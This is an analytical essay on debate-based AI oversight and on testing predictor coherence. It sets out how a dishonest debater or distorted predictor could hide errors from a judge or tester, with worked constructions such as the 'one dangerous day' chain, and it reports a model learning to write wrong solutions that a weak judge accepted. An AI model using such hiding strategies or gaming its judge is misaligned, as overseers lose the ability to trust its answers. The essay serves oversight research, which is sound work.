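An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its sub-claims have little effect on the probability of its conclusion. More exactly, it is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing each sub-claim's probability by less than ε changes the conclusion's probability by less than ρε. The main theorem uses ρ = 1/2.

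Suppose a true conclusion depends on ten sub-claims all being true. A dishonest estimator can assign each sub-claim a probability of 0.9, given that the earlier ones are true. This implies a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, for the conclusion. The estimator has made a true conclusion look unlikely while being off by only 0.1 on each sub-claim. The honest prover can expose only one of these small errors.

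Now suppose the conclusion rests on nine separate pieces of evidence and is true if at least five of them hold up. If the estimator again gives each piece a probability of 0.9, the conclusion still has a probability of 99.9%. The conclusion would look doubtful only if the estimator were badly wrong about several pieces, and the prover could then expose a large error.

Only completeness requires stability. Without it, the AI system may be unable to defend a true answer, but it still can't gain by defending a false one with an unstable argument, because the soundness result covers those arguments too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for usefulness and not for safety. The loss of usefulness could be large, however. Barnes pointed out that the definition of stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step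 to be correct.

### Evidence that may not be independent

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a way to make unstable arguments stable. Wherever the argument relies on a single human judgment, the prover supplies several pieces of evidence for it and the protocol takes a majority vote. John von Neumann used the same method in 1956 to show how to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The protocol repeats the voting at every level of the debate, so the amount of evidence multiplies with each level. If each vote uses five inputs and there are four levels, every original judgment needs 5⁴, or 625, pieces of evidence.

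The pieces of evidence also have to be independent. If nine independent witnesses are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 99.9% of the time. If all nine repeat the same newspaper report, the majority is right only 90% of the time. The theorem requires each piece of evidence to be very likely correct even after we learn how all the others turned out.

The protocol doesn't check this, and no amount of questioning the judge would establish it, because that requires knowing how the evidence was produced. This matters for safety as well as usefulness, because a dishonest prover could present nine versions of one mistake as nine separate findings. The estimator might correctly predict that all nine will convince the judge, and the conclusion would still be false. The voting method therefore makes more honest arguments acceptable, but safety then depends on information from outside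 the debate.

### Does this solve the original problem?

Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods like debate. She had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness. A judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also rejects honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the protocol enabled the judge to accept the honest arguments in the examples from her original post.

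Irving agreed with her. He and Brown-Cohen had said in their post that they hadn't resolved whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of AISI's safety case sketch, questioned her conclusion. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realized that only completeness was in question, and that the result should be significant news to them.

These positions are compatible. The theorem settles whether an honest debater with limited computing power can stop an obfuscated argument from being rewarded, which was in doubt in 2020. But it doesn't make the long, delicate honest arguments from the physics debates acceptable.

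Barnes saw two remaining hopes. One is that the problem is rare, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct, as she had suggested earlier, or because most things an AI system knows have a short, stable argument. A possible exception is a system that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations. It might know what a sentence means but have no such argument for it. The human debaters in her experiments, though, might have found more stable arguments if they had looked for independent lines of evidence.

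The other hope is a protocol that can detect when the debaters would easily find a flaw if there was one. This would help with long arguments that depend on every step, if the debaters understand the subject well enough to know where an error would be. Prover-estimator debate cannot take that understanding into account.

Irving also said that most debate experiments since 2020 had been too small or otherwise too weak to detect obfuscation. Pfau proposed an experiment that might detect it. The debaters would see a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, while the judge would see only their arguments. The dishonest side could offer a correct proof that uses a different method, so the honest side would have to explain why one proof is more natural than the other. It isn't obvious what independent evidence could support that explanation.

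### Experiments with trained models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. They debated multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Stronger commercial models judged the debates, using a majority vote over several checks.

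Guan and Hou trained the models for up to 100 rounds, updating the estimator every round to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and the prover every fifth round. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 0.6, and the prover's average score was mostly negative. A measure of how far the prover had moved from the original model remained almost flat, so training had hardly changed its behavior. Versions with three billion and eight billion parameters did no better, though the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds.

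In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 0.5.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't reliably turn into something that ordinary training can learn, and they consider the failure structural, not just a matter of scale. Their experiment is too limited to establish that. Their small models struggled to write sensible sub-claims at all, and they list model size and shallow debates among the likely causes. They also trained the estimator directly on verdicts about sub-claims, whereas in the theoretical protocol the judge gives a verdict only in the last round. They didn't test obfuscation either, since they built no arguments with hidden flaws and didn't measure whether the prover was hiding any. The result shows that the protocol can be hard to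 train, but not whether it would work against obfuscated arguments if training succeeded.

Larger experiments in 2026 used simpler forms of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the same model also played a critic that attacked each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

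Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the length of the critic's responses. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. They settled on limits of up to 150 words, which may be too short to explain a subtle flaw.

Other results suggest that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of debaters and judges on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better at this than the judge, and made no difference in the two where it was not. Even a strong critic would not help against an obfuscated argument, since it could identify the answer as wrong but could not show the judge why.

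Debate has also helped human judges, but not enough to make their judgments reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, short of the more than 90% that the OpenAI team had aimed for, even though these debates contained no deliberately obfuscated arguments.

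### A simpler protocol and a limit on all of them

Barnes had called the title of the 2025 paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected a revised version to change it. The paper still had its original title in October 2026, when Brown-Cohen and three other researchers published a successor to the protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with a simpler rule. The first debater splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The opponent can then either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or choose a sub-claim at random for the next round. If the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive, the first debater loses.

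Suppose the first debater claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support some conclusion, and lists 66 that do, each as a separate sub-claim. If fewer than half of the 99 really do, at least 17 of the sub-claims must be false. An opponent who picks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false one, without knowing anything about the papers. If the debater had listed only 50 papers, a single false sub-claim would remove the majority. The opponent might have to check all 50 to find it, so the rules can reject that argument as too sensitive.

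Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, written here as S. They assign each sub-claim a weight so that every set of errors that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. S is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. It is about 4 when the debater claims 66 papers and 50 when it claims 50. If a conclusion holds only when all its sub-claims are true, S equals the number of sub-claims.

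The opponent chooses sub-claims in proportion to their weights, so it has at least a 1/S chance of choosing a false one. Over d rounds, the chance of following the error all the way to the judge is at least 1/S^d. With S = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so 300 repetitions would catch a false claim about 99% of the time, even if the full argument had 99³ (970,299) end points.

This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. It works for each individual question instead of only on average, and each debater has a winning strategy that doesn't depend on what the other does. But it covers the same class of arguments, so an honest debater still needs an argument that isn't too sensitive.

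Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's answers to questions but not how they arrive at them. Finding an error then takes a number of questions proportional to S^d. Suppose an argument has three levels, every claim depends on 99 sub-claims all being true, and the questions at the end are all different. To judge the argument correctly at least 90% of the time, whether or not it is sound, someone has to ask at least 776,000 questions, even if they can see the entire argument and have an honest opponent helping them.

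Every earlier theoretical protocol for debate also treats human judgment as a black box. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use more information about the judge or exploit the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the first debater, but they don't have one. A tester who can only question a predictor may face a similar limit when looking for one bad link in a long chain of answers.

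## How could a predictor bury an inconsistency in a chain of linked queries?

A predictor can bury an inconsistency by giving a wrong answer about a whole, adjusting its answers about the larger parts to match, and leaving its answers about the smallest parts accurate. In a chain of about a thousand links, the contradiction can then show up in only one of 1,023 checks.

### How debate maps onto prediction

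| In a debate | With a predictor |
|---|---|
| The conclusion | The answer that people act on |
| A step in the argument | A linked answer |
| The inference from sub-claims to a claim | A coherence check |
| The judge | The tester |
| The dishonest debater | A predictor with distorted answers |
| The honest debater | Nobody |

When an inconsistency is buried, almost every check passes but the answer people act on is wrong, much as an obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through steps that are almost all true. Barnes and Christiano wrote about arguments, so extending their problem to predictors is an inference, and the two cases match only partly.

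The biggest difference is that the tester has no opponent to help it. Work on checking long computations suggests how much an opponent can help. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), two parties disagree about the result of a computation, and a referee must decide who is right without running all of it. Each party reports a short fingerprint of the computer's state at the halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the parties first diverge in the second half; if not, they first diverge in the first half. Repeating this about 40 times narrows a trillion-step computation to a single disputed step, which the referee runs itself. *Refereed Learning* (2025), which applies a similar idea to black-box models, notes that such protocols are simpler and much more efficient than those that rely on one untrusted party.

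A tester with only one predictor has nothing to compare the predictor's answers with, and a second copy would only repeat them. An opponent would be less useful against a true obfuscated argument, though, because it couldn't locate the flaw either.

One of the tester's two advantages over a judge is that the tester, not the predictor, chooses the questions and how to split them. In a debate, the dishonest side decides how to split its claim, and Barnes and Christiano's recipe depends on choosing sub-claims that are about 50% likely to be true.

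The other advantage is that the predictor keeps no memory between queries. Its answers are therefore like entries in a fixed table, and a contradiction in the table can't move while the tester looks for it. Cross-examination gives a judge something similar, by questioning saved copies of a debater, but the tester gets it with every question. (The table is only approximately fixed if the predictor averages over randomly sampled explanations, which Bengio and colleagues allow.)

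Another difference is that both debaters know from the start that an obfuscated argument is wrong, while a tester may have no reason to suspect a particular answer.

### A plant that must run for 1,024 days

In an invented example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a chemical plant has to run for 1,024 days without an accident. According to the posterior, the plant has a 0.999 chance of getting through each day if it has got through all the days before. Its chance of getting through all 1,024 days is therefore 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 0.36, but the predictor returns 0.90.

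A tester could check this answer by halving the period. The tester would ask for the chance of no accident on days 1 to 512, and then on days 513 to 1,024, given that there was none before. By the chain rule, the product of the two answers must equal the answer for the whole period. The tester can then split each half in the same way, reaching single days after ten rounds of halving. This takes 2,047 questions and 1,023 product checks, one for each split.

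If the predictor returns 0.90 for the whole period and is accurate about everything else, the first check exposes the inconsistency. Each half has a true probability of 0.599, and 0.599 × 0.599 is 0.36, not 0.90. To pass that check, the predictor has to raise its answers for the halves, which then conflict with its answers for the quarters.

### Why the violations always add up to the same total

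Moving the contradiction around doesn't reduce it. To see why, we can measure each violation with natural logarithms, which turn products into sums. If the answer for a period is W and the answers for its halves are L and R, the violation is

v = ln W − ln L − ln R.

This is zero if the check passes exactly, and positive if W is too high for its halves.

Take a period of only four days, with daily answers a, b, c and d. There are three checks:

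- **Whole period:** ln W − ln L − ln R
- **First half:** ln L − ln a − ln b
- **Second half:** ln R − ln c − ln d

When we add these up, ln L and ln R cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves ln W − (ln a + ln b + ln c + ln d), the gap in logs between the answer for the whole period and the product of the daily answers.

The same thing happens in a chain of any length. Every period between the whole and the single days appears in two checks, once as the whole and once as a half, and the two appearances cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For the plant, the violations add up to

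ln 0.90 − 1,024 × ln 0.999 = −0.105 + 1.025 ≈ 0.92.

This total depends only on the answer for the whole period and the daily answers, so changing the 1,022 answers in between cannot alter it. If the predictor also raised every daily answer from 0.999 to 0.9999, all 1,023 checks would pass. Its answers would then be coherent but false, and the tester would need outside facts to expose them, such as records of how often similar plants have accidents.

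Bengio and colleagues make a related claim that when a predictor builds an answer from a chain of intermediate statements, the answer can't be plausible at every step and still harmful in its conclusion "for free". The telescoping sum supports this for the plant and puts the total inconsistency at 0.92, but it doesn't determine which checks have to fail.

The sum can be zero even when the answers are incoherent, because positive and negative violations can cancel. Small violations can also add up to a large one. If every check were off by 0.001 in the same direction, the answer for the whole period could be 2.8 times what the daily answers imply.

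### Spreading the contradiction thinly

When all the days are equally risky, the predictor can move the contradiction down one level by adjusting both halves equally. This doubles the number of failing checks and halves the size of each violation.

| Period whose answer conflicts with its halves | Failing checks | Violation in each | Answer given | Answer implied by the halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
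| 1,024 days | 1 | 0.919 | 0.900 | 0.359 |
| 512 days | 2 | 0.460 | 0.949 | 0.599 |
| 256 days | 4 | 0.230 | 0.974 | 0.774 |
| 32 days | 32 | 0.029 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 2 days | 512 | 0.0018 | 0.9998 | 0.9980 |

By the last row, each violation is small enough to look like rounding. Real tests have to tolerate small errors, so they can miss violations this small. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed only if it would give a bettor a sure profit of at least 0.01. Each violation involving a 16-day period would give a profit of about 0.007, so none of the 64 would count as a failure. The violations in two-day periods would give less than 0.001.

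A tester can counter this by comparing the chances of an accident instead of the chances of avoiding one. The predictor puts the chance of an accident over two days at about 0.0002, while its daily answers imply 0.002. This nearly tenfold difference appears in all 512 two-day checks, half of all the checks. Spreading the contradiction evenly therefore hides it only from a tester who looks at absolute differences. The predictor would also have to be wrong about every period longer than a day, which is 1,023 of its 2,047 answers.

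### One dangerous day

The contradiction is much harder to find if nearly all the risk falls on one day. Suppose the plant restarts a reactor on day 700 and has only a 0.40 chance of avoiding an accident that day. Each of the other 1,023 days is safer than before, with about a 0.9999 chance of avoiding an accident, so the chance of avoiding one on all of those days is 0.90. The true probability for the whole period is still 0.90 × 0.40, or 0.36.

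Now suppose the predictor treats day 700 as an ordinary day whenever a question covers more than one day. It returns 0.90 for the whole period and 0.949 for each half. The check on the whole period passes, since 0.949 × 0.949 is 0.90. Each quarter gets 0.974, so the checks on the halves pass too. If the tester keeps halving, every check passes until the one that splits days 699 and 700. The predictor gives 0.9998 for the two days together, but 0.9999 for day 699 and 0.40 for day 700. That check has the full violation of 0.92, and the other 1,022 have none.

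The single failing check could also be at a higher level. If the predictor ignored the restart only in questions covering more than 32 days, its answer for a 64-day period would conflict with its answers for the two halves. The failing check can be at any of the ten levels, and is hardest to find at the bottom, where there are 512 checks.

The checks that pass don't show the tester where to look. At each split, both halves have the same answer, so neither looks more suspicious. The telescoping sum for each half would show that the whole violation lies in the second half. But the tester needs all the daily answers for that half to calculate its sum, and by then it will have seen the 0.40 for day 700.

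With an honest second predictor, the tester could reach day 700 after ten splits by always searching the half on which the two predictors disagreed. Both would give 0.949 for the first half, but the honest one would give 0.38 for the second half. However, a tester that knew one predictor was honest wouldn't need to test the other.

This version also requires much less distortion than the evenly spread one. Only the answers for the ten periods of two or more days that include day 700 are wrong, out of 2,047 answers in total. A tester who picks questions at random will usually get accurate answers.

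### When finding the contradiction means factoring a number

In the plant example, a patient tester can always ask about all 1,024 days. In the prime-factor example from debate, the chain is too long for that. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a version in which a debater falsely claims that no interval contains a factor, and an opponent who can't factor the number has to check every interval.

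The same construction works with a predictor, although applying it this way is again an inference. The tester asks for the probability that RSA-2048 has a prime factor in a given range, starting with all numbers up to its square root. Exactly one of its two prime factors lies in that starting range, so whenever a range is split in half, the probabilities for the halves must add up to the probability for the whole. The violations telescope as before, using ordinary differences instead of logarithms.

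Suppose the predictor returns 0 for every range with more than one number in it, but does the division and answers correctly when the range is a single number. Every check then passes except the one where the predictor returns 0 for a pair of numbers and 1 for the factor in that pair. A tester who could quickly locate the failing check in every such case could also factor large numbers quickly.

In this example, however, the error is easy to detect. A standard test shows that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so the tester knows that the answer for the whole range is wrong and can ignore it without locating the failing check. Similar errors are more worrying in questions for which no such test exists.

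Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2017) study a more general version, called Wrong Proof, in *Towards a Unified Complexity Theory of Total Functions*. A small circuit with n input bits returns any requested line of a proof that has 2ⁿ lines. Two of the lines contradict each other, and the rules of the proof system never lead from truth to falsehood, so at least one line must break the rules. The task is to find such a line, and anyone who is shown one can quickly confirm the mistake.

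Goldberg and Papadimitriou prove that a fast method for Wrong Proof would solve every problem in five well-studied families of search problems, and they report that it would solve factoring too. Researchers have long believed that factoring is hard, though nobody has proved it.

Wrong Proof is the closest published counterpart to a buried inconsistency. Its circuit, like the predictor, is a fixed function that answers one question at a time and keeps no memory. But a line of a proof is either right or wrong, whereas a probability can be slightly off. The searcher in Wrong Proof also knows from the start that a mistake exists, and can inspect the circuit.

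How hard it is to find the mistake depends on the length of the proof. *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (2026) points out that if someone writes out the whole proof, a program can find the mistake in polynomial time by checking each line. The 1,024-day chain is short enough to write out and check this way.

It also matters whether the tester knows that a mistake exists. Goldberg and Papadimitriou cite a result by Komargodski and colleagues that, in problems of this type, which are guaranteed to have a solution, the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to the size of the circuit's description. The hard part is computing which queries to make. In the plant example, a tester who has checked only the longer periods has no such guarantee. No amount of computing could identify day 700 from answers that don't distinguish one day from another, so the tester has to ask about that day itself.

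### What hiding costs and what finding costs

| Example | Rule that produces the contradiction | Wrong answers | Failing checks | Work needed to locate one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal days | Understate the risk about tenfold for any period longer than a day | 1,023 | 512 | Very little, if the tester compares accident risks as ratios |
| One dangerous day | Treat every day as ordinary in any period longer than a day | 10 | 1 | Up to 1,024 questions about single days |
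| Prime factors | Return 0 for any range longer than one number | About 1,000 | 1 | Factoring RSA-2048 |

All three rules are short and take almost no computing to follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same imbalance in debate, where a dishonest debater can use an efficient strategy that forces an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem.

When only one day is dangerous, doubling the length of the chain adds only one wrong answer but doubles the number of days the tester may have to ask about. Potash paid about 4.4 cents a question for the most expensive model. At that price, all 2,047 questions about the plant would cost around $90, so the tester should ask them all. The full set would cost around $90,000 for a chain with a million links and around $90 million for one with a billion.

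The tester may be able to find the inconsistency with fewer questions, because it can ask anything. For example, it could ask, "Given that an accident happens during the 1,024 days, does it happen in the first 512?" The correct probability is about 0.08, because day 700 is in the second half. If the predictor's rule doesn't cover questions of this form, it will answer correctly, and the tester can find day 700 with nine more questions like it. If the rule does cover them, the predictor will answer about 0.51, and it will need only about ten more wrong answers to keep day 700 hidden.

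Each new form of question therefore takes the predictor little extra work, but only if the rule already covers it. The tester can keep inventing forms, such as asking whether the plant's insurer will pay a claim for damage on a given day, or whether the fire brigade will be on standby. How hard an inconsistency is to find probably depends more on how many such forms exist than on the length of the chain. Debate offers little evidence on this, because the dishonest side in a debate chooses how to split the argument.

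Training may also affect which kind of inconsistency survives. Bengio and colleagues want the training objective to penalize incoherent answers. If it penalized the square of each violation, the total penalty for the 512 small violations would be 1/512 of the penalty for the single large one. If training checked answers at random, it would find the large violation only about once in 1,023 checks, but the penalty would then be severe.

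### Does the predictor need to contain the location of its flaw?

None of the three rules requires the predictor to know where the inconsistency is. A predictor that treats every day in a longer period as ordinary will be wrong about the plant whichever day is dangerous, without any special rule for day 700. In the prime-factor example, the predictor couldn't work out the location even if it were designed to. In Barnes and Christiano's logic example, the dishonest debater can also build the argument without finding out which claim is false.

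The rule for longer periods could also arise by accident. A predictor might learn to use average accident rates for questions about long periods and the plant's schedule for questions about single days. The resulting contradiction would be just as hard to find as a harmful one.

A predictor that doesn't contain the location of its flaw can't keep the flaw away from places a tester is likely to look. An engineer would probably ask first about days with a restart or major maintenance, and might find day 700 within a few questions. A rule that avoided this would have to depend on what testers tend to check, which would make it more complicated.

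An inconsistency produced by a general rule also appears in small cases. The tester could describe an imaginary plant that has to run for 16 days, with a restart on day 11, and carry out all 15 checks. A predictor that ignores restarts in longer periods would fail one of them. A predictor could pass this test if its rule applied only to real plants, or to one particular plant, but it would then have to tell those plants from invented ones. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing a debater with planted problems, which has the same weakness.

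So it is hard to make the rule behind a flaw both simple and well hidden. A broad rule is simple but shows up in small tests, while a narrow one escapes them but has to specify more about when it applies. In a comment on that post, Barnes suspected that even when an AI system's knowledge is hard to verify, as with translation learned from text in one language, it might be difficult to construct a lie that didn't soon contradict itself. Barnes was guessing about debaters, and nobody has measured how this applies to predictors.

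## Are honest predictors incoherent too?

Honest predictors are incoherent too, because any predictor with limited computing power will contradict itself on some questions. Current language models do so even on fairly ordinary ones. So finding a contradiction doesn't show that the predictor's errors serve a harmful end.

### Why a fast predictor can't always be coherent

It can be hard even to tell whether a list of probabilities is coherent. Suppose a predictor gives A a probability of 0.8, B a probability of 0.3, and "if A, then B" a probability of 0.6. The third statement is false when A is true and B is false. A and B are both true with a probability of at most 0.3, so A is true without B with a probability of at least 0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5. "If A, then B" can therefore have a probability of at most 0.5, which conflicts with the predictor's answer of 0.6.

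*Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) introduces the general problem with these three numbers. Given n basic facts, each true or false, there are 2ⁿ possible worlds, so 50 facts give more than 10¹⁵. A list of probabilities is coherent if we can spread a total probability of 1 over the worlds so that every statement on the list gets its stated probability.

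Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. If a suitable spread exists, there is one that uses at most one more world than there are statements, so anyone shown it can check it quickly. But no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most researchers believe no such method exists.

A tester usually wants to prove that no spread fits the answers. If the answers are incoherent, some set of bets against them wins in every world, and such a set would be a proof. But confirming that a set of bets wins in every world is itself NP-hard, and the tester may have to check all 2ⁿ worlds.

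The proof of NP-completeness uses graph coloring, which also shows how a predictor's answers can contradict each other even when every small set of them is consistent. Suppose a capital district is surrounded by a ring of 101 other districts, each of which borders the capital and its two neighbors in the ring. For each district, the predictor assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of red, green and blue. It also assigns a probability of 1 to bordering districts having different colors. These answers can't all be right. The ring can't use the capital's color, so it would have to alternate between the other two, which is impossible with an odd number of districts. But if we leave out any one district, the answers about the other 101 are consistent.

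An honest predictor could easily give these answers, because each seems reasonable. In this example, a tester only has to count the districts, but for a large, irregular network, deciding whether three colors are enough is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from loops. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also found a fast method for statements that each involve at most two facts, provided the connections between facts never form a loop.

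These results concern the tester, but a second group, which Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, applies to the predictor itself. A Bayesian network describes a set of variables by giving the probability of each one for every combination of its direct causes. These numbers never conflict, and together they determine every other probability. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating the other probabilities exactly is NP-hard. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even estimating them to within, say, 0.1 is NP-hard.

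This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Some of its variables are coin flips that represent a guess at the solution, and others indicate whether the guess obeys the rules. The probability that the final variable is true is above zero only if the puzzle has a solution.

Suppose a tester gives a predictor the description of a network as context, and the predictor always answers quickly and repeats the stated probabilities correctly. If P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved, then for some networks its answer about the final variable must conflict with those probabilities. Like the distorted predictor in the chemical plant example, it would get the whole wrong despite getting each part right.

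These are worst cases, and many networks are much easier. Dagum and Luby later found a fast randomized method for networks in which a variable's direct causes never change its probability by too large a factor. Huggins concludes that near-certainty makes the problem hard. Much everyday forecasting may not involve near-certainty, but computer code, legal rules and mathematics are full of certainties.

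### What logical induction guarantees

Mathematics is an extreme case because coherence requires a probability of 1 for everything that can be proved. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a coherent predictor must give it the same probability as 1 + 1 = 2. A predictor that hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give it a probability of 0.1.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that a predictor like this can meet. It treats the predictor's probabilities as daily prices in a market, where a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true. A slow program proves one theorem after another. The traders are programs that must choose their trades for day n in time polynomial in n.

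A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible gains grow without bound. For example, a market that always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents would lose 50 cents a day to a trader who bought one share every day. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets this standard. It combines a growing number of traders into one, limiting each trader's budget. On day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the total gain stays below a dollar however long the market runs.

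A logical inductor's probabilities become coherent in the limit, and they pick up patterns before proofs are found. If a program can quickly generate a list of theorems, then for large enough n the inductor gives the nth theorem a high probability by day n, even if proving it would take millions of days.

A tester can't use any of this to predict what will happen on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate how long provable statements will take to approach a probability of 1. The standard also permits any finite loss, so the market would still be a logical inductor if its prices on the first million days were replaced with nonsense or deliberate distortions. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical, and nobody is proposing to build the Scientist AI predictor this way.

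Logical induction does suggest one difference between honest and distorted reasoning. A rule such as treating every day as ordinary in questions about longer periods repeatedly produces the same kind of contradiction. A logical inductor would eventually have to drop the rule, because a trader who noticed the pattern could keep profiting from it, but a predictor whose distortion didn't come from a lack of time might keep it.

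### How incoherent current models are

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the two most coherent models in Potash's October 2026 tests. Their direct answers differed from the answers implied by their other probabilities by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Potash mainly measures these gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which give more weight to differences near 0 and 1. The average gaps in log-odds ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

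To separate noise from lasting contradictions, Potash asked some questions in three different wordings. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem. Gemini's more often stayed on the same side of zero. (The estimates are rough, since they come from only 83 comparisons per model.)

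The pattern of gaps looks much like what an honest predictor would produce when it finds some problems difficult. Gaps were close to zero in most problems that stated every number. They were largest when a claim depended on several linked sub-claims and the problem described the reliability of the sources only in words.

One mistake could be traced exactly. A lab had tested batteries from two production lines, and its technicians had chosen which ones to charge slowly. Potash asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly regardless of which line it came from. DeepSeek V4-Pro's answers about each line were correct and implied 0.605, but its direct answer was 0.6735. The model had instead given the exact success rate among the batteries that the technicians had chosen to charge slowly. There was no sign that a hidden goal caused the error.

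Models built to return probabilities have similar problems. In 480 pairs of questions, Li and colleagues asked Jev for the probability that a label applied and the probability that it did not. The sum of the two differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated answers would explain. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested linked pairs for perfect coherence using four inequalities, with almost no tolerance for rounding. No model satisfied all four on more than 0.206% of the pairs in any subject area.

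Paleka and colleagues tested a wider range of laws in 2024. The table shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from that year, failed each check on prediction-market questions. It also shows how closely violations of each law tracked forecasting errors across all the forecasters they tested, on both market questions and questions generated from news articles.

| What must hold | o1-mini's failure rate | Correlation with error, market questions | Correlation with error, news questions |
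|---|---|---|---|
| P and "not P" sum to 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get equal probabilities | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P + Q = "P or Q" + "P and Q" | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "P and Q" stays within the limits set by P and Q | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "P or Q" stays within the limits set by P and Q | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| "P or Q" = P + "Q but not P" | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
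| Chain rule, two steps | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain rule, three steps | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Law of total probability | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

How closely forecasters followed the chain rule was the best predictor of their accuracy on both sets of questions, while following several other laws had almost no predictive value. Part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more coherent and more accurate. A forecaster that knows nothing can also satisfy the complement law, the paraphrase check and the law of total probability by answering 0.5 to every question, though it would fail the chain rule.

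A contradiction is weaker evidence of distortion if the predictor often contradicts itself anyway. In Potash's data, the gap exceeded 0.5 log-odds in 25 of 130 comparisons for Gemini but in only 2 of 130 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Suppose that one predictor in 1,000 is distorted, and that a distorted one would certainly show a gap this large on a particular estimate of harm. Finding the gap would raise the probability of distortion from 0.1% to about 0.5% for a predictor as incoherent as Gemini, and to about 6% for one as coherent as GPT-6.1 Sol. Distortion is easier to detect in more coherent predictors, but even then a single contradiction would usually come from an undistorted one.

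### Which signs would point to a distortion?

If a predictor's errors served some goal, we might expect them to be mostly in one direction. Across many questions, a guardrail distorted like the one in the hospital example would give direct estimates of harm lower than the implied ones.

But ordinary models' direct answers can also be higher or lower on average than their implied ones. Gemini's direct answers were lower by 0.11 log-odds on average, and by 0.32 on Potash's hardest group of questions, which were about fictional people and companies. Gemini might therefore show the suspicious pattern when used as a guardrail, even without a hidden goal. Claude Haiku's direct answers were higher than its implied ones on average. For most of the models, differences between individual questions mattered much more than any average difference between direct and implied answers.

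*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), the largest study of direction, asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. Every model leaned consistently, and the study classified 14 as optimistic and two as pessimistic. But its score is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, which would be the same if the answers for success and failure were swapped. The score therefore shows that most models make the total too high, but not that they favor good outcomes. A test for harmful direction needs some other check, such as comparing a whole with its parts.

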